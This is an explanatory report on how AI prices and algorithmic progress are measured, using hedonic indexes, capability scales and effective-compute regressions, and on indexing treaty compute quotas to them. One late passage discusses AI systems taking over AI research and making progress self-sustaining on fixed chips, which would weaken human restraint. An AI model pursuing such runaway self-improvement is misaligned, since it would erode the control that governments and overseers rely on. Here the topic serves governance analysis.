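The most detailed index is in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. For every month but the last, Zhu took the prices from old web pages saved in the Internet Archive.

A computer has a speed and a memory size, but no specification tells a buyer how capable a language model is. Zhu therefore used 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combined them into a capability scale, which gives each model a single number, θ:

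logit(*s*) = *a*(θ − *d*) + error

Here *s* is the model's score as a share of the maximum, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logit of *s* is ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], which stretches differences between scores near 0 or 100 percent. On a benchmark with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0, a model with a capability of 1 should score about 73 percent and a model with a capability of 2 about 88 percent. On a harder benchmark with *d* = 2, the same models should score about 27 and 50 percent.

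Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and few people run new benchmarks on old models. Zhu links old and new models through ten "anchor" benchmarks, which have enough scores from both before and after July 2024 and still distinguish between recent models. Zhu estimates the anchors' difficulty first and holds it fixed while fitting the other 54 benchmarks. This stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the whole scale, but it means that a flaw in any anchor affects every model's estimate. Forty percent of the anchor scores come from developers reporting on their own models.

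The capability number then takes the place of speed in a hedonic regression:

ln *p* = *α* + *β*θ + *δ*ₜ

Here *β* is the price gradient, or how steeply price rises with capability, and *δ*ₜ is the time effect. Zhu estimates the regression over a moving 13-month window and keeps only the latest monthly change, as Ivancic and colleagues proposed for consumer prices. Short windows matter because the gradient has been falling. If the capability estimates are taken at face value, a model one standard deviation better than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times in the last.

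### Falling prices that a matched-model index misses

Between January 2025 and July 2026, Zhu's matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year (0.07 in logs). The hedonic index fell by 40 percent a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). A fall of *x* in logs is a proportional fall of 1 − *e*^−*x*.

The gap has the same cause as the one for Intel's desktop chips, whose list prices had stopped changing. AI companies tend to launch a better model at about the same price as the model it surpasses, and they seldom cut the older model's price by much. The decline in the hedonic index came entirely from rising capability rather than lower average prices.

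The decline was also uneven, coming in steps as new models entered the market. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of it, and the index did not fall over the last seven months. Starting the calculation one month later lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short period cannot support a forecast.

A change of data source can look like a large fall in prices. The first version of the paper, dated September 2026, ran through August and reported an annual decline of 0.73. Only for August did Zhu take prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the index fell by about a third that month. But the median price change was zero among the 203 models for which Zhu could find prices in both July and August. The November version therefore ends in July. A statistical agency that had published the August figure on schedule would have reported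 a fall in prices that probably did not happen.

### Six suspect benchmarks

If a model's training data included a benchmark's questions, the model can score above its real capability. Researchers call this contamination. In a price index, it makes new models look better than they are, so the index overstates how fast prices fall at constant quality.

Zhu planned to test for contamination by comparing models released before a benchmark's publication, which cannot have trained on it, with models released afterward. Seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so there was nothing to compare. Zhu also tested whether models with the same overall capability but from different years scored differently on a benchmark, after allowing for scores that bunch up near the maximum. This test could be run on nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag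 and WinoGrande. That is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The new ranking of models was almost the same as the old one (a correlation of 0.998), but the price index changed a great deal because a regression uses the distances between models as well as their order.

For example, suppose a model rated 1 costs $1 and a model rated 2 costs $2 in the first month, and a model rated 3 enters at $2 in the second. In the first month, price doubles with each point of capability, so the new model would have cost $4 then, and the index falls by 50 percent. Suppose a different scale rates the same models 1, 3 and 4. The order is the same, and the new model is still one point above the next best. But on this scale price doubles every two points, so the new model would have cost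 $2.83 in the first month, and the index falls by 29 percent.

Something similar happened in Zhu's data. Removing the six anchors barely changed how much the models on sale improved, which was about one and a half standard deviations on either scale. It did lower the price gradient, so each improvement was worth less. The size of the effect depends on how the regression handles errors in the capability estimates:

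| Treatment of the estimates | Gradient, all anchors | Gradient without the six | Cut in annual rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken as exact | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Replaced by expected true values | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Replaced by 20 random draws per model | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The gradients are medians across the windows, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals. Zhu chose the third treatment in advance and used it for the headline rate of 0.51. It draws 20 plausible values of each model's capability, repeats the calculation for each draw and combines the results. The draws add noise, which flattens the gradient even with all ten anchors included, so dropping the six reduces it by less. The exclusion cuts the rate by roughly half under the other two treatments, but under the third Zhu can't establish that it changes the index at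 all.

Across these choices, the estimated decline ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, or from 29 to 59 percent, and Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right. If two agencies used the two extremes to deflate the same spending, their figures for the quantity of AI services would differ about 16-fold after five years. The exercise shows how heavily the index depends on benchmarks that nobody can now check, but it can't confirm that the six benchmarks are contaminated, since Zhu's own test picked them.

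This matters more for a quota than the price figures do. A ranking would be enough for a rule that applied to the ten most capable models. But a quota that allowed a state a set number of units of capability would require a measure of how far apart models are, which near-perfect agreement on rankings would not provide.

The rest of the audit had mixed results. Zhu's scale agrees well with people's preferences between models and with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many of the same scores. Zhu considers this weak evidence, since almost any competent measure would pass this test. The data were too sparse to show whether capability is one thing or several, such as knowledge and reasoning, that should be priced separately. More encouragingly, the scale is most precise for the strongest models, because people test them on the most benchmarks, and a quota's drafters would care most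 about those models.

### The price of a completed task

A buyer wants an answer or a working program, and models differ in how many tokens they use to produce one. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, so their answers can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

The price per token and the cost of reaching a given level of performance can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell by roughly two-thirds, although each token cost nearly three times as much.

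The September version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling because models' token use had grown faster than token prices had dropped. The November version withdraws that result. Zhu had calculated the price per task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks. But the only available token counts were from July or August 2026, and Zhu had applied them to earlier months too. Two-thirds of the observations therefore relied on counts taken later, and the index could not reflect changes in any one model's token use.

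The results were also unstable. An index estimated over the whole period rose by 0.31 a year in logs, one with 7-month windows rose by 0.79, and one with 13-month windows fell by 0.48. The three indexes cover different months. All three uncertainty intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with either a rising or a falling price per task.

### The cheapest model that can do the job

Other researchers ask how little a buyer could pay for a given level of performance. Their estimates are much higher than Zhu's.

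Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these models, the cost of achieving a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it came from only 19 models.

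In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that prices fell by a factor of 13, or 92 percent, a year. They summarize *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report by Emberson and Roodman for the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

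In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built an index from such prices. They sorted the models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models, into capability tiers and took the lowest price in each tier. A chained Fisher index of these prices fell by 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens at the same capability. Models' answers to benchmark questions also grew about 2.2 times longer each year. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as many comparable answers (35 / 2.2), which means the price of an answer fell by about 94 percent a year.

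### Why the rates differ

| Index | Prices it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each listing over time, per token | Jan. 2025–July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listings, per token | Jan. 2025–July 2026 | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models, per benchmark run | Apr. 2024–Nov. 2025 | 80–90% |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest route to a score | Since 2023 | 92% |
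| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model per tier, adjusted for longer answers | 2023–2025 | 94% |

Much of the gap comes from following the cheapest model instead of the whole market. Suppose three equally capable models cost $1 each, and a fourth enters at 10 cents. The lowest price falls by 90 percent, while the geometric mean of all the prices falls by only 44 percent. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that offered poor value in their own data, the annual factor fell by almost half. They point out that such models may have advantages that the benchmarks don't measure, such as speed.

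The whole-market average suits a deflator better if many buyers stay with expensive models. For a quota, the cheapest route is more informative, since a state with a limited allowance would presumably look for the most efficient model it could run. But a low price doesn't always reflect efficiency, because a company may sell below cost to win customers or cut its margin when a rival appears. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these effects by looking only at models that anyone can download and host, where competition leaves little room for markups. After they also adjusted for cheaper hardware, prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

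How fast costs fall also depends on the period and the level of capability. They fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level. Roodman and Bye estimate that they initially fall by a factor of 75 a year, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found a factor of 31 for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 for the lowest. An index that keeps adding new levels of capability will therefore fall faster than one that follows old levels.

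The weight given to each model may also matter, but public data rarely show how much of each model customers buy. Zhu gives every listing roughly equal weight, but was able to test usage weights for 56 models in 2025. Weighting by tokens sold raised the annual price decline from 1.94 to 3.07 in logs, or from 86 to 95 percent. Even the unweighted rate for this group was nearly four times Zhu's headline rate, so the choice of models and months may matter more than the weights.

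The OECD paper *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) combines data on models' prices and performance and finds that quality-adjusted prices declined over about two years. Its data include models for images and sound, which Zhu leaves out. It also averages quality differently, across all offerings, so a model that ten providers host counts ten times. This is a crude substitute for weighting by sales, since providers are more likely to host popular models, but it gives little weight to a popular model that only its developer sells.

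The OECD's scale also requires an assumption about how far apart models are in quality. For speech recognition, quality is one minus the share of words the model gets wrong. If that share falls from 10 to 5 percent, measured quality rises from 0.90 to 0.95, or by about 6 percent. A user who has to correct the transcripts might say that quality had doubled, because there are half as many errors to fix.

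All these indexes hold performance fixed, so none of them measures what a customer who always buys the best model pays. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per run. A government that tracked only the falling price of old capabilities could underestimate how much computation the newest ones use.

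### From a price index to a quantity of AI

Korinek and McKelvey used their price index as a deflator to estimate how much AI the United States produces. They started from the electricity that AI data centers use, converted it into hours of operation for each type of chip, and valued those hours at rental prices. By this estimate, spending on AI compute grew from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

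There is almost no data on how companies divide computation between training models and running them, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an equal split. Spending on running models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, while the effective price fell by a factor of 16, so the quantity of output grew about 39-fold. For training, they multiplied the growth in physical compute by a published estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, and got growth of nearly ninefold. The two growth rates average 2,290 percent for 2024.

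Physical compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew by a factor of about 3.1 in the same year. Under a quota set in these quality-adjusted units rather than H100-equivalents, the same chips would have counted as growth of about 24-fold.

The larger figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If only a quarter of the compute had gone to running models, the same two growth rates would average about 1,540 percent. The choice of deflator matters even more. With Zhu's hedonic index for 2025 in place of the 94 percent decline, output from running models would have grown fourfold instead of about 39-fold. Using the cheapest model in each tier also assumes that buyers get the full benefit of falling prices, although Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that many people use powerful models for simple tasks.

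They also admit that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate, as an upper bound, that counting all these quality gains as final output would have added two percentage points to US GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025. The real addition is probably much smaller, because a model that does better on a science test doesn't make the businesses that use it proportionally more productive.

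### Software and AI in official statistics

In a 2026 note for the Federal Reserve Board, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran examined how the government measures software prices. According to Zhu, they found that the software deflators in use carry essentially no quality adjustment, and agencies follow matched models by default. If an agency treated AI services the same way, it would record a price decline close to Zhu's 7 percent and miss most of the improvement in AI models.

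The usual caution about hedonic methods would also make the larger estimates hard to accept. Korinek and McKelvey note that agencies regard quality-adjusted declines of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers, even for semiconductors. Waiting to include new services also causes errors. Korinek and McKelvey cite Hausman's 1999 estimate that American consumer price statistics overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include cellular service.

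Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose a more direct approach in *Counting AI*, a 2026 blueprint for the Brookings Institution. According to Zhu, they recommend that agencies use benchmarks to adjust AI prices for quality. Zhu's results show that an outsider can do this with public data, but that a defensible choice of benchmarks or error treatment can more than halve the estimate. An agency producing an official index would need to publish those choices and the range of results they produce.

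Korinek and McKelvey suggest starting with a satellite account, a set of supplementary statistics that leaves headline GDP unchanged. Statisticians could then revise their methods without changing any figure that other policies depend on. The account could also include free use of AI, which revenue figures exclude, because the proposed method measures the computation that companies perform rather than what customers pay.

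Some of the data would have to come from new surveys. Zhu wants monthly token counts for completed tasks, and Korinek and McKelvey want information on margins and how companies divide their compute. Someone has to collect the token counts as tasks are completed, because a company may change or withdraw a model before a statistician can test it.

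## Measuring algorithmic progress by regression

Falling AI prices partly reflect cheaper chips and thinner margins, but a quota written in FLOP becomes less restrictive only as developers need less computation to reach a given capability. Researchers estimate this decline in required computation with regressions similar to hedonic ones, using training compute in place of price and capability in place of a computer's speed and memory.

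### From a time effect to effective compute

Suppose we know the training compute, *C*, and the capability, θ, of many models from different years. The regression is

ln *C* = *a* + *b*θ − *g*ₜ

Here *b* measures how steeply the required computation rises with capability, and −*g*ₜ is the time effect. If *g* rises by ln 3, or about 1.1, over a year, developers need a third as much computation at the end of the year as at the start to reach the same capability.

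To compare training runs from different years, we can ask how much computation a model from year *t* would have taken in a base year, 0. Its capability is the same either way, so only the time effect changes:

ln *E* = *a* + *b*θ − *g*₀ = ln *C* + *g*ₜ − *g*₀

*E* = *C* × exp(*g*ₜ − *g*₀)

*E* is the run's effective compute. If *g* has risen by ln 3 since the base year, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24. This is the same step as deflating spending on computers, with the operations needed for a given capability in place of the price. They have fallen to a third of their base-year level, so dividing the run's operations by a third gives the quantity at base-year efficiency.

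The formula assumes that *g* is the same for every developer in a given year and at every level of capability. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### The 2024 estimate

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for more than 400 language models on three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, came with enough information to use, and the main analysis included no more than three from any one paper. The measure of quality was the model's loss, *L*, which is lower the better the model predicts the next word. The basic equation was

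*L* = *A*/(*N*e^(*nt*))^*α* + *B*/(*D*e^(*mt*))^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and *D* is the amount of training data. Better algorithms make a model perform as if it had more of both, at annual rates *n* and *m*. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so *g* rises by *n* + *m* each year.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the computation needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to threefold. One reason the interval is wide is that developers adopted better algorithms and bigger computers at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate by regression. Fishery scientists similarly cannot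 isolate the effect of a device that every boat adopts at once.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of this number because they had seen no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that some innovations might help large training runs much more than small ones.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) challenged the assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year. A laboratory can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and computation to buy. If laboratories with better algorithms also train on more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates progress. If they train on less data because their algorithms are better, the regression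 overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent in one case and 93 percent in another.

There is little evidence on which way the bias runs. Controlled experiments that hold algorithms fixed put *β*, the effect of extra data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 regression put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has *β* in its denominator, so it could be about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce it from threefold a year to about 13 percent a year. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways, and the original paper attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

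### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Predicting the next word in a Wikipedia article is also a narrow measure of what a model can do. Benchmarks test more useful skills, but most of the recent ones become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale covering 179 models. Epoch AI applies the same method to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

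As in Zhu's scale, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Suppose the old one has a difficulty of 0, and that both separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply:

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
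| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | 98% | 73% | 4 |

Model B's score on the old benchmark gives it a capability of 2. Model B scores 27 percent on the new benchmark, which implies that the new benchmark has a difficulty of 3. Model C scores 73 percent on the new benchmark, which gives it a capability of 4. The old benchmark alone would measure Model C poorly, because a few mistakes in the answer key could change the result considerably. Model A does not need to take the new benchmark, where it would score only about 5 percent.

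The actual procedure estimates all capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores, whereas Zhu fixed the anchor benchmarks first. The published index then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities.

The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these are. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence without changing its questions. Finally, a single number doesn't show where a model is specialized. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images.

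*Messier* (2026), a separate collection of test results, ranked 74 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84. As with Zhu's scale, agreement on the order is weak evidence about the distances between models.

### How the slope changes the answer

To estimate algorithmic progress from this scale, Ho and colleagues turned the regression around and put capability on the left:

θ = *k* ln *C* + *h*ₜ

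Here *k* is the capability gained from more computation, and *h*ₜ is the capability contributed by better algorithms. Solving for ln *C* gives the earlier equation, with *b* = 1/*k* and *g*ₜ = *h*ₜ/*k*.

The estimate of *k* came from families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods, so algorithms could not explain the differences within a family. Three families had enough data, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *h* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation required for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

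The average conceals large differences:

| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Annual efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |

A low *k* means that extra computation helps little, so better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The last row probably understates algorithmic progress, because newer models have both more computation and better algorithms, and the regression attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to computation. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. An official index would need a rule for such cases, set before anyone saw the results.

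### Estimates from 2 to 60

Tracking only the most efficient models gives much higher rates, as tracking the cheapest models did for prices. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any before them. The median rate across capability levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average was 60-fold, but the author chose the weights by judgment. These figures describe how quickly developers can catch up with an existing capability, not how quickly the frontier advances.

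In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess for algorithmic progress of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. The estimate covers all training compute, including what developers use after pre-training. Its author, Anson Ho, who led both of the regression studies above, suggested that the number was a rough personal judgment.

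Another approach is to fix one old capability level and track the resources needed to reach it, much as a matched-model index follows one product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The comparison is clean, but GPT-2's level is far below anything a quota would be meant to control.

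Some of the published figures are similar, but their agreement is weak evidence for any one rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the 2024 regression on training, the second is a guess by Amodei, and the third is the price study by Gundlach and colleagues, which measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

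The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year for algorithmic progress, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Over three years, threefold annual progress multiplies effective compute by 27 and 60-fold progress multiplies it by 216,000, so a treaty could not simply adopt a midpoint.

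### A time effect that depends on scale

The main technical objection is that algorithmic progress has no single rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by removing innovations one at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

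The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over a typical older model, but the combined features gave only a 7.9-fold advantage. Adding published estimates for innovations that could not be tested still left the total below 100-fold.

The rest of the gain appeared when they trained models of different sizes. They compared the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, with the transformer, the design that replaced it. At a fairly easy level of loss, the transformer needed about an eighth as much computation. At a harder level it needed about a 29th. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives these savings:

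| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The first two sources depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in logs. Overall progress was about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about ten seconds at full speed, the total gain may be only 20-fold, or roughly 31 percent a year.

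In index terms, the time effect varies with quality level. Better algorithms have changed the slope of the relation between compute and capability as well as its height, so *g*ₜ should be *g*ₜ(θ). IBM's economists handled a similar problem by giving each class of technology its own price level. If a treaty body applied the 3,360-fold multiplier to a run of 10^16 FLOP, it would overstate the run's effective compute by a factor of 168.

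The measured rate of progress in image recognition also depends on the chosen accuracy level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the computation needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88 percent accuracy, near the best then available, the halving time was 0.67 months. An index maker could get almost any rate between these by choosing the accuracy level.

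Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger transformers of one fixed design. The transformers' efficiency advantage over an LSTM of matching scale grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over a simpler transformer stays at a factor of two. The first comparison shows rapid algorithmic progress even though the design hasn't changed. The choice of base year had a similar effect on American GDP before chaining. A chained index would not solve this problem, however, unless its drafters also decided at what scale to measure each link.

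### How well the objection holds up

The strongest evidence for scale dependence comes from very small models. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI notes in its review that the trend could change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, and the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain. That test covers errors in the slope but not the possibility that the slope changes with scale.

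The review also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Since larger scale cannot explain this improvement, better data might be the cause. Gundlach and colleagues make a convincing case against a single multiplier, but their estimate of 2.1-fold a year is a poor guide to recent progress because they did not experiment with data and their study stops in 2023.

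Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual formula is wrong and offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both equal 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling *A* alone changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both raises capability to 40,000. If capability worked this way, a cap on the size of training runs would eventually stop capability from growing too.

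But they also suggest that algorithms may favor large runs only because laboratories expected to keep scaling up, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget. A lasting cap would give them a strong reason to do so, just as Japanese carmakers had a strong reason to improve their cars. Past data therefore can't settle how much a cap would slow progress.

### Improvements that training compute does not explain

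Even a regression with the right functional form leaves out some of what makes models better. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, but developers now improve models substantially afterward, for example by training them to reason through problems step by step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Developers publish too little about the compute they use for this later training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

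Estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data, which no one can separate from gains from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, and Epoch AI's review suggests that better data explains most of the recent gains. This matters for a quota because data can contain the results of someone else's computation. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. A regression that counts only the small model's training compute would record a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency, which a laboratory without access to the teacher could not reproduce.

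Third, the regression omits the computation a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model often scores higher if it works on each question for longer, so its benchmark score depends on the computation used during the test as well as in training. All the models that advanced the frontier of the 2025 capability scale after October 2024 were reasoning models. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP matches an older one trained with 10^26 only by reasoning at length, the regression records tenfold algorithmic progress, although part of that gain comes from extra computation on every question.

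Running a model can take a lot of computation. Gundlach and colleagues note in their price study that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on one benchmark of abstract puzzles. If a quota on all computation also applied a multiplier from such a regression, it would count this computation twice, once as operations performed and once as supposed progress in training.

### Finding better algorithms under a cap

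If researchers need a lot of computation to discover better algorithms, a tight quota would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the quota. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the number of operations in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware.

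A cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Even the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on hardware with less than a tenth of an H100's speed.

These counts could understate the effect of a cap because they leave out failed experiments and most of the work of checking that an idea still helps in large models. They could also overstate it, since researchers with less computation could run smaller experiments or run their hardware for longer. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap that would have had little effect in 2020 might have more in 2028.

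A bigger limitation is that Barnett counts every innovation equally. Half of the innovations could account for far more or less than half of the efficiency gain. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson argues that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such improvements can show little benefit in small experiments. The transformer fits this argument poorly, since it was the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study and took little computation to develop. But its inventors did not have to prove that it would work at today's scale.

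The worst case for a quota is that AI systems take over the research and keep accelerating it on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15 percent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that recent models have raised it by about 9 percent at most. But in Tadepalli's (2026) simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which held computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of cases. The rate of efficiency progress affected the result more than all the other inputs combined. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest rates, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

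## Building a capability-adjusted compute unit, and where the analogy fails

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, so the parties to a treaty that lowers its compute quota to match will dispute which rate to use. Several writers have nonetheless called for such an adjustment, usually in a few sentences and without a formula.

### Existing proposals to index compute limits

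*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports the idea of stating a legal threshold in the effective compute of a base year. The idea comes from price statistics, where economists state incomes in the prices of a base year. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level effective compute, the number of physical operations it allowed would fall automatically as algorithms improved. The article lists two obstacles. Calculating effective compute requires choosing a measure of performance, and there is no agreed method. The adjustment also ignores other changes in risk, such as those from better defenses.

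Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) come closer to a procedure in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They propose a global "pause button" that would stop training runs above a compute threshold. An expert panel would regularly revise the threshold using broad capability tests, and could adjust it if a new model reached a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. Because such tests are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin. They leave the choice of tests to further research.

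They don't give a formula, but the simplest version would be

*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) × *C*(new) / *C*(old)

Here *Q* is the limit, and *C* is the smallest amount of training compute known to reach the chosen level of performance. If that record falls from 8 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a limit of 10^25 falls to 2.5 × 10^24. This version ties the limit to the most efficient developer, and estimates of progress are much faster in studies of record-setting models than in regressions on many models. One false report of a very small training run could also lower the limit for everyone.

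Other proposals rely on negotiation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. Under an early text of the treaty, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. The text acknowledges that algorithmic progress will make dangerous systems cheaper to train, but doesn't specify how far the threshold should move.

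Some writers want thresholds to rise instead. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), regulators intend to raise the common threshold of 10^26 FLOP over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP for a similar reason. They think a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve. This suits a regulator who has to examine every model above the threshold, but a quota's drafters want to limit what anyone can build.

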